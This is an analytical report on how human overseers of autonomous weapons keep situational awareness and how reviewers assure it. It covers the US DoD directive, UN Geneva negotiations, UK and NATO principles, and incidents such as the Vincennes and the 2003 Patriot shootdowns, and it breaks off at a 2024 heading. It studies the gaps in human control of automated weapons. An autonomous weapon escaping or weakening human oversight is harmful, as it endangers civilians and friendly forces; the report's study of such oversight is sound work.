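# Situational awareness and assurance for human overseers of autonomous weapons in operation

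## What an overseer of an autonomous weapon does and needs to know

Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon can select targets and use force against them without further human action. A person is still accountable for the result. This person, the overseer, is an operator or commander who watches the weapon in use and may stop it. The overseer needs situational awareness, which consists of perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. Assurance is the separate work of giving other people good grounds to believe that the overseer has this awareness.

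People have long supervised automatic machinery in factories and cockpits, but the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the force that follows, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2021). While the weapon is running, someone has to find out whatever the user did not know at activation, unless someone has made sure beforehand that it cannot matter.

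### Three classes of weapon

According to *Filling the Empty Box*, an essay from the European Society of International Law, the US Department of Defense and the ICRC word their definitions of an autonomous weapon slightly differently but apply the same core test, which is whether the weapon can select and engage targets without human intervention. The department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the American forces, provides a fuller set of definitions.

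Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Within that limit, the weapon can still do a good deal by itself. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian drone raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the final targets on their screens, but each drone could adjust its flight path after losing the radio signal. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 essay in Just Security, classifies the raid as semi-autonomous. It also gives an older example of an autonomous weapon, the Israeli Harpy, a drone that has been able to detect, attack and destroy radar transmitters by itself since the early 1990s.

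An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is a kind of autonomous weapon, though readers often assume it is only partly autonomous. It can fire without anyone's permission, but an operator can step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, gives the popular names: a person is "in the loop" of a semi-autonomous weapon, "on the loop" of a supervised one and "out of the loop" of a fully autonomous one.

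The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, is an awkward example of the supervised class. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, meaning that the drone can carry out the whole mission and the operator can intervene if something goes wrong. But Just Security also cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive described an operator who makes the final call on each target, which would make the Altius semi-autonomous. A commander can move the drone from semi-autonomous to supervised without modifying the aircraft, by changing the standing order from "fire when I approve" to "fire unless I object". If the operator then stops paying attention, the weapon can still fire, whereas under the earlier order it would not have.

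So an outsider cannot tell a weapon's class from its hardware. A 2021 United Nations report described the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya, including the Turkish Kargu-2 drone. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous there. The manufacturer disputes this and says that a human operator is meant to carry out its strikes.

*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should extend to the software that assigns targets to a whole fleet of drones, since that software makes the selection. The paper also sets a far higher bar for autonomy than the directive does. It says nobody has fielded "true end-to-end" autonomy, meaning a machine that plans its own route, finds its target and chooses how to strike, and that Russia's V2U drone comes closest, though it later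 says Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". The Harpy arguably meets the directive's definition without doing most of those things. A White House memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. No new version appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 definitions still apply.

### Commander, operator, reviewer

Three people or groups influence what the weapon does, and they need to know things at different times. In a hypothetical example, officials in the capital approve a system of radars, cameras and small interceptor missiles for shooting down drones. Two years later, the commander of an airbase authorises its use in automatic mode from evening until dawn, and a sergeant sits at the console overnight with a stop button.

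The commander needs most of their information before activation. They need to know what the system can and cannot tell apart and what is likely to be in the sky that night. The sergeant needs information second by second. The reviewing officials had to judge in advance whether future overseers could do this job. For most autonomous weapons in the United States, three senior officials must approve before formal development and again before the weapon enters service. Certain supervised defensive systems skip that senior review and go through the ordinary procurement process.

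These people also have to share what they know. The commander may have switched to automatic mode assuming that no friendly aircraft would fly before dawn. If one does fly at two in the morning, the sergeant is the one who can see it, but may never have heard about the commander's assumption.

### Why accountability depends on knowledge

The laws of war bind people, and a weapon cannot break them or be held responsible for breaking them. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the ICRC, explains that the law requires those who plan, decide on and carry out attacks to limit the effects of their weapons. They can limit only the effects they can reasonably foresee. The user of an autonomous weapon does not know at activation when or where it will apply force, and the surroundings can change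 before it does. For example, enemy soldiers may leave a house, which then stops being a lawful target, or civilians may move in next to a lawful target.

How long the duty to keep checking lasts depends on when the attack begins, and lawyers disagree about that. On one interpretation, an attack begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. Boulanin and colleagues hold that it begins at activation, because from then on anything in the area that fits the weapon's target profile is in danger. If they are right, the attack has already begun while the sergeant is watching an empty sky, and the sergeant already has a duty to cancel it if a target proves unlawful.

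The law rests on a principle of fairness, that people should answer only for what they could foresee and prevent. A sergeant could not have foreseen the shot if the screen never showed the approaching aircraft, and could not have prevented it if everything became visible only half a second before launch. Blaming the sergeant in either case would unfairly make one person take the blame for the rest of the system.

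The test is what a person *could* have foreseen, so it does not reward ignorance. A commander who activates a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict has chosen to act without that knowledge and is responsible for the choice. A reviewer who approved a console that could not show the danger is likewise responsible for approving it. When knowledge is missing, responsibility tends to shift to more senior people and to earlier decisions.

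Official statements can blur the difference between being responsible for a weapon's use and being in the loop. NOTUS's news report *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official as saying that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". The official is right about who is responsible, but also said that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reads the policy as requiring human judgment about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not a person in the loop. On that reading, an operator can be responsible without having seen the particular target.

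Just Security describes a hypothetical case in which a commander's information is accurate but out of date. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt single tanks across the area and one strike breaks the law, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the formation as a target is responsible for that strike.

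### What there is to know

The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley set out the standard account of situational awareness in 1995. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, illustrates its three levels with a tactical commander. At the first level, perception, the commander has basic data on the location, type and capabilities of the forces. The second, understanding, means grasping how the appearance of several enemy aircraft affects the commander's own objectives. At the third, projection, the commander can predict how and where those aircraft will attack, early enough to choose a response. Each level builds on the one before, so an error in the basic data carries through to the forecast.

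Endsley's levels describe how well a person knows something, but don't specify what the person has to know about. In *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study published by the Swedish Defence Research Agency, Musco Eklund (2020) compared how states and campaigning organisations define human control and found some recurring elements. Three of them concern knowledge: understanding the weapon, understanding the environment, and predictability. Musco Eklund warns that words like "understanding" have no settled meaning until someone applies them to a specific case.

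The table does that for the airbase at two in the morning, when an unannounced medical helicopter is flying in from the north. Its rows cover the system's state (mode, health, sensors and so on), environment and likely behaviour. All details and numbers are invented.

| | Perception | Understanding | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System state** | The console reads "automatic", and the north camera is offline. | Without that camera, the system is sorting objects to the north by radar alone. | The camera takes four minutes to restart, so this will not improve in time. |
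| **Environment** | Something is flying low and slowly, 5 km to the north. | It is a medical helicopter. | It will reach the landing pad in 100 seconds. |
| **Likely behaviour** | The system has labelled the object hostile and put it first in the firing queue. | On radar alone, the system gives that label to anything low and slow that sends no identification signal. | It will fire when the object comes within 2 km, one minute from now. |

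The bottom right cell contains what prompts the sergeant to press the stop button, and it is the hardest to fill. A sergeant who has only the first two rows complete knows that a camera has failed and that a helicopter is coming, but has no reason to connect them. To do that, the sergeant needs to know the labelling rule, either from training or from the screen. The left-hand column is easier to fill because a designer can put most of it on a display.

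An overseer also needs to be able to influence the system, which for the sergeant means having a stop button that works. The table leaves this out because it covers only knowledge. Puscas, drawing on work by the engineer Matthew Johnson and colleagues, calls this ability directability and lists it as one of three properties that make an autonomous system controllable. The other two are observability, which lets a person monitor the system's status, and predictability, which lets them understand how it behaves.

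### Awareness as one of three ways to keep control

Boulanin and colleagues distinguish three means of controlling an autonomous weapon, and watching it is one of them. Puscas reports that diplomats and experts now widely accept this division.

- **Limits on the weapon.** Its makers and users restrict the types of target, the duration and area of operation, and the scale of the effects, and they build in ways for it to deactivate or fail safely.
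- **Limits on where it is used.** A commander uses it only where there are no civilians, or keeps them out for as long as it is active.
- **Interaction during use.** A person supervises the weapon and intervenes where necessary.

Two camps at the workshop behind the study disagreed about the future of human control, but both expected users to apply all three kinds of measure, at least for now. One camp held that better technology could eventually remove most of the need for the user to exercise control during an attack, while the other held that the law requires human judgment however good the machine becomes. They would therefore disagree about how long the third kind of measure will stay necessary. Musco Eklund found central actors divided on a related question, whether operators must always be able to cancel an operation.

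The three means can partly substitute for one another. If the base commander closes the airspace until dawn, the sergeant no longer has to tell helicopters from drones, because there should be no helicopters. If the interceptors cannot fly beyond 2 km, the sergeant does not need to watch anything farther out for its own sake. Each limit set in advance reduces what the overseer must know live. If nobody watches a weapon after launch, such limits must replace live oversight entirely.

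The other controls rest on assumptions, though, and the helicopter is a case where one of them fails. Puscas describes live supervision as a way for a person to step in when the other controls falter or when events on the ground no longer match the plan. Relying on it for more would be a mistake, because people cannot stay attentive to a quiet screen for hours, and Puscas calls the expectation that they will "unreasonable". A design in which only the sergeant can keep a missile from hitting a helicopter depends entirely on its least reliable part.

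### What assurance adds

Even if the sergeant has the awareness in all nine cells, the reviewers in the capital cannot know it, because they made their decision long before that night. An investigator who arrives the next morning is hardly better placed to know. The awareness has to be real, and assurance exists so that people who were not in the room can check that it is.

The reviewers therefore need to know that trained operators, late in an uneventful shift, notice a failed camera and realise how it affects the system's judgment of objects in the north. Only tests on people can establish this. An engineer can verify in an afternoon that the display shows the status of every camera, but not that operators will notice a failure. Asking the operators is not enough either, because a sergeant who has missed the failure will sincerely report that all is well. Puscas describes how operators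 come to over-trust systems that work properly for a long time, so a sergeant whose system has a spotless record may have stopped checking it.

The claim must also state the conditions it covers. Operators who catch the failed camera on a clear night with one aircraft in the sky may miss it in fog with thirty. Reviewers therefore need to see the conditions alongside the result, usually in an assurance case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. If the commander later runs the system outside those conditions, the sergeant cannot rely on the reviewers' approval.

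## What the rules require an overseer to know and a reviewer to check

No treaty sets out what the overseer of an autonomous weapon must know. The existing requirements come mainly from national policy, and the American directive on autonomy in weapons covers screens, training and tests in considerable detail. There is also a non-binding international text, but in the final days of negotiation states deleted most of its language about understanding the weapon.

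### The American directive

The general standard in the Department of Defense directive is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", which leaves room for a ship's missile defence and a long-range drone to meet the standard in different ways. It also gives a reviewer little to check. The more specific requirements are more useful, and three of them concern the interface:

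- Trained operators must readily understand it. For example, it should show clearly which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform.
- It must give transparent feedback on the system's status.
- It must give trained operators clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions.

At the invented airbase, a console could meet all three requirements without showing the sergeant the medical helicopter. It could state that the system will fire unless the sergeant objects, show that the north camera is offline, and have a stop button that the sergeant knows how to use. The second requirement covers the system's status, but none of the three mentions its surroundings. Under the directive, the interface is meant to help operators make informed decisions about targets, so a strict reviewer could insist that the console also show the surrounding airspace.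 A lenient reviewer could approve the console for meeting the three requirements alone.

The directive deals with the weapon's behaviour mostly through training. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained in what the system can do and how to use it. They must also review the training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the limits of the system's autonomy in realistic conditions, including when an enemy is trying to fool it. The sergeant would have to learn the radar-only labelling rule in a classroom. Under a further clause, the technology and its data sources should be transparent to "relevant personnel", who must be able to audit and explain them, but the clause does not specify whether those personnel include the person at the console.

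The directive also requires the weapon to complete each engagement within a time, an area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. This safeguard is valuable, but it works only for intentions that somebody has turned into limits the machine can measure. The base commander's assumption that no friendly aircraft would fly before dawn was never a setting, so the appearance of one would not trigger this safeguard. When the system does ask for input, a sergeant who has not been following events may have only seconds to work out what the question is about.

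### What senior officials verify

Three senior officials review a weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A second review takes place before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. The first review mostly covers designs and plans, and the second covers results.

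| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design has the capabilities that commanders and operators need in order to exercise it. | A demonstration has shown that the system, interface, doctrine and training allow it. |
| Limits | The weapon will stay within the intended time, area and conditions, or else stop or ask. | No separate item. |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon take it into account. | No separate item. |
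| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences. | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in environment, data and use. |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests in realistic conditions, including enemy action. | Tests have assessed performance in such conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly. |
| Operators | No separate item. | Training is adequate and in use, and the interface meets the three requirements. |
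| AI principles | Plans exist for meeting the department's ethical principles. | The use of AI will be consistent with them. |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review. | Lawyers have completed a full review. |

The word "demonstrated" in the first criterion for fielding is important for an overseer's awareness, because it obliges someone to show that people can exercise judgment with that system's screen and training. But the directive sets no pass mark, and it does not specify how many operators must take part, how tired they should be or what share of failures they must catch. A morning's trial with fresh operators who are expecting a failure might satisfy it, but would reveal very little about how the sergeant would perform at two in the morning.

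A weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so substantially that they fall outside what the officials approved. The list does not include changes to the console or to the number of weapons that one person watches, although either could ruin the overseer's awareness without changing how the weapon behaves.

### Exemptions and waivers

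Operator-supervised weapons are exempt from the senior review if they select only equipment as targets and protect staffed installations, crewed vehicles and ships, or deployed uncrewed vehicles. Those protecting installations or crewed vehicles and ships must also be for intercepting attacks that are either very urgent or large enough to overwhelm the defences. The department also exempts semi-autonomous weapons and certain non-lethal ones.

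If the invented airbase were American, its drone defence would probably qualify for the exemption, which depends on how the department intends to use the weapon, because the intended targets are drones. Officials would have to document that reasoning before development and again before fielding. The requirements on interfaces, testing and training would still apply, but no senior official would have to check that they had been met. This is odd, because a supervised defence relies on a person at a console to catch its mistakes, yet it is the kind of autonomous weapon most likely to avoid a senior review of whether that person can do so. Officials may examine that question just as carefully during ordinary procurement, but the directive's list of criteria for senior officials does not govern that process.

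In urgent military need, any of the four senior officials involved in the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review requirements. The waiver does not cover the basic policy on interfaces and tests, so an urgently needed weapon should still have an understandable console.

### The order to rewrite it

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, orders the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. It also calls for yearly reviews to keep up with changes in AI, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it, so anyone who has to comply with the directive should check for a version later than January 2023.

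The administration argues that slow procedures have become a military risk. The memorandum's aims include removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and adapting commercial and open-source AI. With similar urgency, the Pentagon wants its planned Autonomous Warfare Command to reach initial operating capability by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth compared cheap, mass-produced drones to the English longbows at Agincourt. If such drones improve every few months, a model that spends two years in review may be obsolete when it arrives, and troops without it may die in the meantime.

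Within a week, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, wrote to Hegseth to object (Gallego, 2026). He warned that weakening the reviews could lead to weapons striking American troops, allies or civilians in host countries, which might then restrict American use of their bases and airspace. That possibility would give an adversary a reason to manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing such a strike. Gallego asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to limiting civilian harm. He also worried that a revision might compress testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment.

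The two positions are partly compatible. Yearly reviews could keep the requirements current, and much software testing can go faster without getting worse. Testing people is harder to speed up. An engineer can simulate a thousand drone attacks overnight, but testing whether a sergeant notices a failed camera in the sixth hour of a quiet shift takes six hours every time. Programme managers under pressure to save weeks will be tempted to cut back on testing people.

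### The United Nations text

The directive binds only American forces. The nearest international equivalent comes from a group of government experts that met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The group's task was to agree on elements of a possible future instrument, without deciding whether that instrument would be binding. Because the group worked by consensus, a few determined states could get a clause removed.

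The CCW GGE LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the chair's running draft as of 18 December 2025, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that some participants at an online consultation in January objected that the draft no longer mentioned predictability, traceability or reliability. The chair's next draft, dated 5 June, included a clause that states should be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain the operation of these weapons to a sufficient degree.

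The draft report of 7 July still contained the clause. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep it, along with specific measures on human judgment and control and a duty to test weapons in realistic and variable environments. The paper also defended a ban on using these weapons where nobody can anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as the law requires.

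At the experts' last meeting, from 31 August to 4 September, Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as "explainability" and "traceability" had no clear meaning. A delegate from the University of Nottingham replied that AI and robotics researchers already used them, and offered definitions. The delegate defined predictability as the ability to anticipate reliably what the weapon will do in foreseeable conditions of use, and explainability as the ability to understand its inputs, outputs and actions in those conditions. Traceability meant recording and preserving those inputs, outputs and actions so that someone can reconstruct events later. At the airbase, predictability would let the sergeant expect the hostile label, explainability would let the sergeant see why the system applied it, and traceability would let an investigator establish the next morning that the system had applied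 it.

On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft that kept the disputed terms, with changes meant to clarify them. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of that day's meeting, also records a change to the wording on understanding. The chair explained that it was difficult to ensure that people understood a weapon, so the draft would instead refer to ensuring that the weapon "can be understood". This would change what a reviewer has to check, because a clear manual is evidence that people can understand a weapon, while only a test can show that the sergeant understands it.

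The group adopted its final report the following evening. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), in the South Korean news magazine 한겨레21 (Hankyoreh 21), reports that the text made public on 14 September no longer contained the words "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" and "explainable". The magazine found that the text also omitted the ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, and a cap on how many engagements a weapon may carry out by itself. Moon A-young of the peace group Peacemomo, who followed the session in Geneva, told the magazine that investigators would have a weaker basis for working out what went wrong in an accident.

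The deletions did not change anyone's legal duties, because the report was not going to be binding and the laws of war apply regardless. But diplomats who want a future instrument to include a duty of understanding will have to win the argument for it again, starting from a text that no longer contains one in those terms.

### Whose control?

The experts also disagreed about word order. The June draft had "human judgement and control", but some states preferred "control and human judgement". Portugal and Pakistan were among those who resisted the change, because the second version might allow the control to belong to the machine. Pakistan had earlier suggested a way to separate the two ideas. Judgment means deciding questions such as whether a target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Control is the power to act on those decisions by starting an attack, stopping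 it or changing its target. In those terms, a sergeant who recognises the helicopter but has no working stop button has judgment without control.

The second word order seems to have prevailed. In the United Nations transcript of the last day, Türkiye refers to "control and human judgment" throughout the text, and says for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control. Türkiye also said that paragraph 36(d) allows a weapon to act autonomously within mission parameters already authorised by a person. This is puzzling because Hankyoreh 21 lists among the deletions a rule that a weapon could not substantially change its targets or mission parameters without human approval. A softer version of the rule may have survived.

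The chair removed a paragraph from the report on 3 September and renumbered others, so a citation using a number from the July draft may lead to the wrong clause. Paragraph 25, which describes the weapons in question, kept its number. It covers any combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without a human operator's intervention, as quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

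The word "capable" matters for the airbase because the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. The chair recorded this understanding before adoption. An interceptor built to hit drones can also hit a helicopter and kill its crew, so it could be exempt from senior review in Washington because of its intended targets but still count as a lethal autonomous weapon in Geneva because of its capabilities. The Geneva approach is the better starting point for a reviewer concerned about the risk to the helicopter.

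EJIL: Talk! points out a further difficulty with "combination". In a network of sensors and launchers, one radar may find the target, another may confirm it and any of several launchers may fire. The parts that make up the weapon can change from one engagement to the next and may not be known in advance. An overseer of such a network needs to know the state of whichever sensor is supplying the data at the time, even if it belongs to another unit, and a reviewer needs to inspect more than one fixed set of parts.

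*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the treaty's Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 with a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to Russian and American opposition.

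### Britain and NATO

Britain's main rule is JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI from November 2024. It covers AI across the armed forces, not only in weapons, and puts into practice five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. One of these, understanding, requires that the relevant people have an appropriate understanding of AI-enabled systems and their outputs, and that designers build in ways for them to gain it. This goes further than requiring that a system be understandable, because people must actually understand it. However, the word "appropriate" leaves the required level unspecified, as it does in the American directive.

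NATO's 2021 principles of responsible use are closer to the lost Geneva clause. They call for AI applications to be appropriately understandable and transparent, and for people to be able to detect unintended consequences and switch a system off if it does not behave as intended. Türkiye, as a NATO member, had therefore already accepted a general commitment to explainability and traceability when it questioned in Geneva how much predictability anyone could demand of a learning system. These positions are consistent, since a state may accept something as allied policy without wanting it to become international law.

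### Is judgment before launch enough?

The drafting disputes reflect a disagreement about when a person has to know enough. Türkiye's statement implies that authorising the mission parameters beforehand can be sufficient, at least for some functions. In a related legal argument against the clause on anticipating effects, Israel said the law requires a commander to make a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm, using the information available before the attack. Under that standard, unexpected events, which are common in war, do not by themselves make an attack unlawful. The United States opposed the clause on the narrower ground that another paragraph already required states to use these weapons in accordance with international law.

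Critics sometimes underrate this position. An artillery shell can't be called back, and the law has never required gunners to watch the target until the shell lands. Some defensive weapons also have to react faster than a person can think, so requiring live approval of every shot would leave the people they protect undefended. Türkiye added that absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for systems that learn. Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for absolute predictability, only for systems to be predictable.

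The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and its allies start from the fact that the user of an autonomous weapon, unlike a gunner firing a shell, may not know where it will strike. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. The commander's judgment was correct when it was made but wrong by the time of the strike. On this view, requiring predictability puts the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice, since nobody can direct an attack at a lawful target without knowing how the weapon will select its targets.

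The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the experts in March that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. In September, Italy argued for explainability, saying that people who understand how a system reaches its results are better able to spot its biases and prevent unintended engagements. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged that the final report did not fully reflect states' progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiating binding law.

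The camps are closer than a choice between watching and not watching would suggest. The Red Cross itself proposes restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. That decision is made before launch and rules out the bus in advance. The Red Cross would also ban autonomous weapons that target people, because a soldier can surrender or be wounded at any moment and a target profile may not capture the change. Both proposals imply that judgment before launch can do much to keep an attack lawful if the target is of a kind that stays lawful.

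Whether an overseer needs live information depends on whether anything that matters could change between activation and impact, and whether the limits set beforehand would cover it. Probably little could change for a weapon that targets warships in an empty stretch of ocean for ten minutes. But the airbase system runs all night in airspace that medical helicopters also use, so the commander's judgment at dusk cannot be enough, and the sergeant needs live information as well. Israel is right that the law judges commanders on the information they have, but that does not excuse ignorance they could have avoided, which a predictability requirement is meant to prevent.

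### What each text requires

The table compares the texts with the kinds of knowledge an overseer needs. The entries for the final UN report rely on the accounts of it by Hankyoreh 21 and Türkiye.

| Text | System state | Environment | Likely behaviour | Proof | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US directive, 2023 | Transparent feedback on status | Weapon stays within intended time, area and conditions, or stops or asks | Training in the system's functions and limits | Realistic tests; demonstration before fielding, unless exempt or waived | No required picture of the surroundings, minimum time to intervene or pass mark for operators |
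| UN draft, July 2026 | Traceable and explainable operation | No use where effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Adequate predictability and reliability | Tests in realistic and variable environments | No restriction to objects that are military by nature |
| UN final report, September 2026 | Traceability and explainability deleted | Clause on anticipating effects deleted | Predictability and reliability deleted; "control and human judgement" remains | Legal review, which Türkiye reads as subject to each state's own obligations | No cap on autonomous engagements |
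| UK principle of understanding, applied through JSP 936 | Relevant people understand the system and its outputs | Not mentioned | Covered by the same duty of understanding | Means of understanding built into the design | No measure of how much understanding is appropriate |
| NATO principles, 2021 | Understandable and transparent applications | Not mentioned | Ability to detect unintended consequences and switch off | Verification and validation by NATO or its members | General to AI, with nothing specific to weapons |

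## How overseers have lost track of automated weapons

The rules on consoles and training are based on the assumption that a trained person with a clear screen will know what is going on. Official investigators have reconstructed several cases in which American air-defence crews did not: those of the cruiser USS Vincennes in 1988, two Patriot missile units in 2003 and the cruiser USS Gettysburg in 2024. Of these weapons, only the Patriot in its automatic mode meets the definition of an autonomous weapon, since people aboard both ships decided to fire. But all the crews, like overseers of autonomous weapons, had to judge a fast-moving situation from screens and from what colleagues told them.

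### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. Seven minutes later the ship's missiles hit the airliner, killing everyone on board, about 290 people.

The ship's Aegis combat system linked radar, computers and missiles, and its tapes show that it tracked the airliner correctly throughout. According to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the airliner climbed steadily, stayed within its air corridor and transmitted a civilian identification code. But the crew told the captain that the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter, descending towards the ship and gaining speed.

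The fighter label probably came from a quirk of the IFF ("identification friend or foe") equipment, which sends a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. An operator selected the airliner on his screen as it left the airport, but the equipment kept querying an area near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds instead of following the aircraft. That was long enough for a military aircraft on the ground there to answer. The operator saw a code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s and announced it to the crew.

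Investigators never fully explained the altitude mistake. One petty officer kept reporting a descent when his own console would have shown a climb. He may have confused altitude with range, which was falling. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is convinced of a scenario unconsciously distorts the data to fit it. Another crew member remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet just before impact, but the airliner passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell.

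The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of a possible air threat, and he spent much of that time on the gunboats and a jammed gun. The reports of a descent reached him only in the last 20 to 30 seconds. The large displays in front of the senior officers could not show altitude, but a small readout on each console did. The captain's air-warfare adviser did not check the readout directly in front of him, and later explained that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. One officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him.

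Senior reviewers disagreed about how much the altitude mistake mattered. General George Crist thought the adviser's last report might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because the captain still had an unidentified aircraft flying straight at him and ignoring his warnings. But the investigators believed that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computers. The crew trusted one another over the computers, which were right, so too much trust in automation can't explain this case.

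The captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, saw the same aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat to his ship. One of his crew had taken it for a regular flight carrying pilgrims, though the officer who was supposed to have received that report did not remember hearing it. The comparison is a little unfair to the Vincennes, since the Sides was not in a gunfight and the airliner was not heading toward it.

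### The Patriot losses, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units were watching for ballistic missiles, which can arrive too quickly for a person to manage each step of an interception. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it.

On the night of 22 March, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The crew's screen had shown the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the computer's criteria were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The aircraft did not answer the IFF query, most likely because its transponder had lost power without alerting the airmen. The Patriot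 crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed.

The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They also lacked the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

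DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators blamed the transponder and found that the crew had fired "in accordance with existing procedures and rules of engagement". The British board agreed that the transponder had failed but also listed the procedures, the rules and the training as causes. Its account is more useful to a reviewer because the rules need to change if a crew can follow them all and still kill two allies.

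After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted to review any engagement before launch. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who later led the Army's work on the vigilance of Patriot crews, recounts in *Patriot Wars* that units therefore put their launchers on standby, which left the system in automatic mode but unable to fire. In April, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at the battalion's command post ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only for the crews to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker found no ballistic missile but detected a US Navy F/A-18, and the missile shot it down, killing the pilot.

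The official finding was slightly different. Military investigators found that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to a 2004 Washington Post story in the AI Incident Database. Hawley thinks that the crew fired at a track that matched no real object and may never have known the jet was there. If he is right, studying the track more carefully might have revealed the interference, but the officer could have foreseen what the order would do only by knowing the mode. An Army board recommended a reprimand for not aborting the missile in flight, a judgment Hawley considered hindsight.

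Patriot's error rate looks far lower when measured against all coalition sorties than against the system's engagements. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles during a month in which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft, which is about one per 20,000 sorties but nearly one in five of its eleven engagements. A crew deciding whether to fire needs to know the one-in-five figure, because by then the system has already declared a threat. The board found that the Army's largely automatic way of operating Patriot suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft.

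### USS Gettysburg, 2024

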